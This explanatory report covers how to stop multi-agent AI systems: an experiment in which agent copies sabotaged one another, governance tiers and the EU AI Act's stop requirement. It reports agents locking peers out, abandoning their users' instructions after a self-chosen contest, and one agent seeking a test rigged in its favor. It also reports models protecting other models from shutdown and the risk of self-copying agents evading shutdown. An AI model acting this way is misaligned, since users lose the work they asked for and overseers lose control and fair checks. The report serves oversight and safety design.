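Agents that have no common superior may try to stop each other. Anthropic tested this in a four-hour experiment with three agents that had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. The agents were copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and none knew at first that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's access and programs while protecting their own. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the outcomes into four types: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict; and runs that never settled.

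| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, some by a truce that followed a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, some of them after a lockout |

The Mythos models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict, so greater ability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

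In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. In one run, an agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The contest ended the conflict without further sabotage, but the agents decided for themselves which users' instructions to drop.

The experiment suggests that it is dangerous to let peer agents stop each other. When a run ended by force, the agent left running was the one that had locked the others out, and nobody had checked whether it was the one that should continue. An overseer can avoid much of this risk by giving agents no control over each other's accounts and by naming one person or system to decide who may change the shared program. An orchestrator would also have been well placed to notice that the three instructions conflicted.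 But Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately, used only its own models, and didn't test whether the agents would obey a stop order from a person.

Relying on one agent to shut down another may be equally unwise. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being instructed to. It is uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary use. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. A stop mechanism made of ordinary software avoids this risk because it contains no model that could act to protect another.

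### When nobody owns all the agents

Suppose the merger team's accounts agent belongs to an accounting firm, its contracts agent to a law firm, and its market agent to a research company. The buyer can't switch off any of these agents itself, so it has to ask each owner to do it. If each of five owners independently has a 90% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. The buyer also can't inspect the agents to check whether they have deleted the confidential documents they received.

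Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers according to who can govern them:

| Tier | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|
| One organization owns every agent | That organization can stop them all |
| Several organizations share a set of rules | Each owner can stop its own, and the shared platform can suspend any agent from trading there |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each owner can stop its own, and nobody can stop them all |

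In the middle tier, owners can agree in advance on a stop clause. It might require each owner to halt its agents within ten minutes of a signed request, prove that they have stopped, and return or delete any data. The platform can enforce part of this by blocking an agent that doesn't comply, though the agent may still be running elsewhere. The agents also need reliable identifiers so that everyone knows which ones a request covers.

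Even withdrawing an agent's credentials is difficult on the open internet. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Existing systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, but short expiry times work poorly for long-running agents.

A failure can also spread through a marketplace or a collection of tools that many companies' agents use, and then no single operator can halt it. Individual platforms have circuit breakers and procedures for reversing changes, but Reid and colleagues say no standards body has brought the operators together to make these measures work across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's agents over a false alarm. An operator that expects lawsuits from interrupted businesses may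 wait too long to halt the agents.

The worst case considered is an agent that copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. The original owner could cancel every account the owner knew about and still leave copies running. Limits on spending and on the number of copies make this less likely, but they have to be in place before the agent starts.

### The legal duty to provide a stop

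Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state.

The duty has not yet taken effect. It was originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties whose dates the amendment changes, and CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the dates:

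- **December 2, 2027**, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include judging whether a person is creditworthy, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The merger team would probably not count as high-risk, because valuing a company isn't among the listed uses. If the same five agents assessed people's loan applications, the duty would probably apply.

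A "safe state" requires more than an immediate halt. An agent that stops halfway through moving money between accounts could leave a customer worse off than if it had finished, so designers need to decide which actions agents should complete, reverse or abandon. A button that stopped an orchestrator but left its subagents working would be hard to defend as a safe halt. The Act doesn't mention subagents or set a time limit for the stop, though, so providers will have to work out these details themselves or take them from technical standards.

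The law also helps less when agents have several owners. The duty applies to each high-risk system, so a bank's agents and a credit agency's agents might each have a working stop button without anyone having one that stops both.
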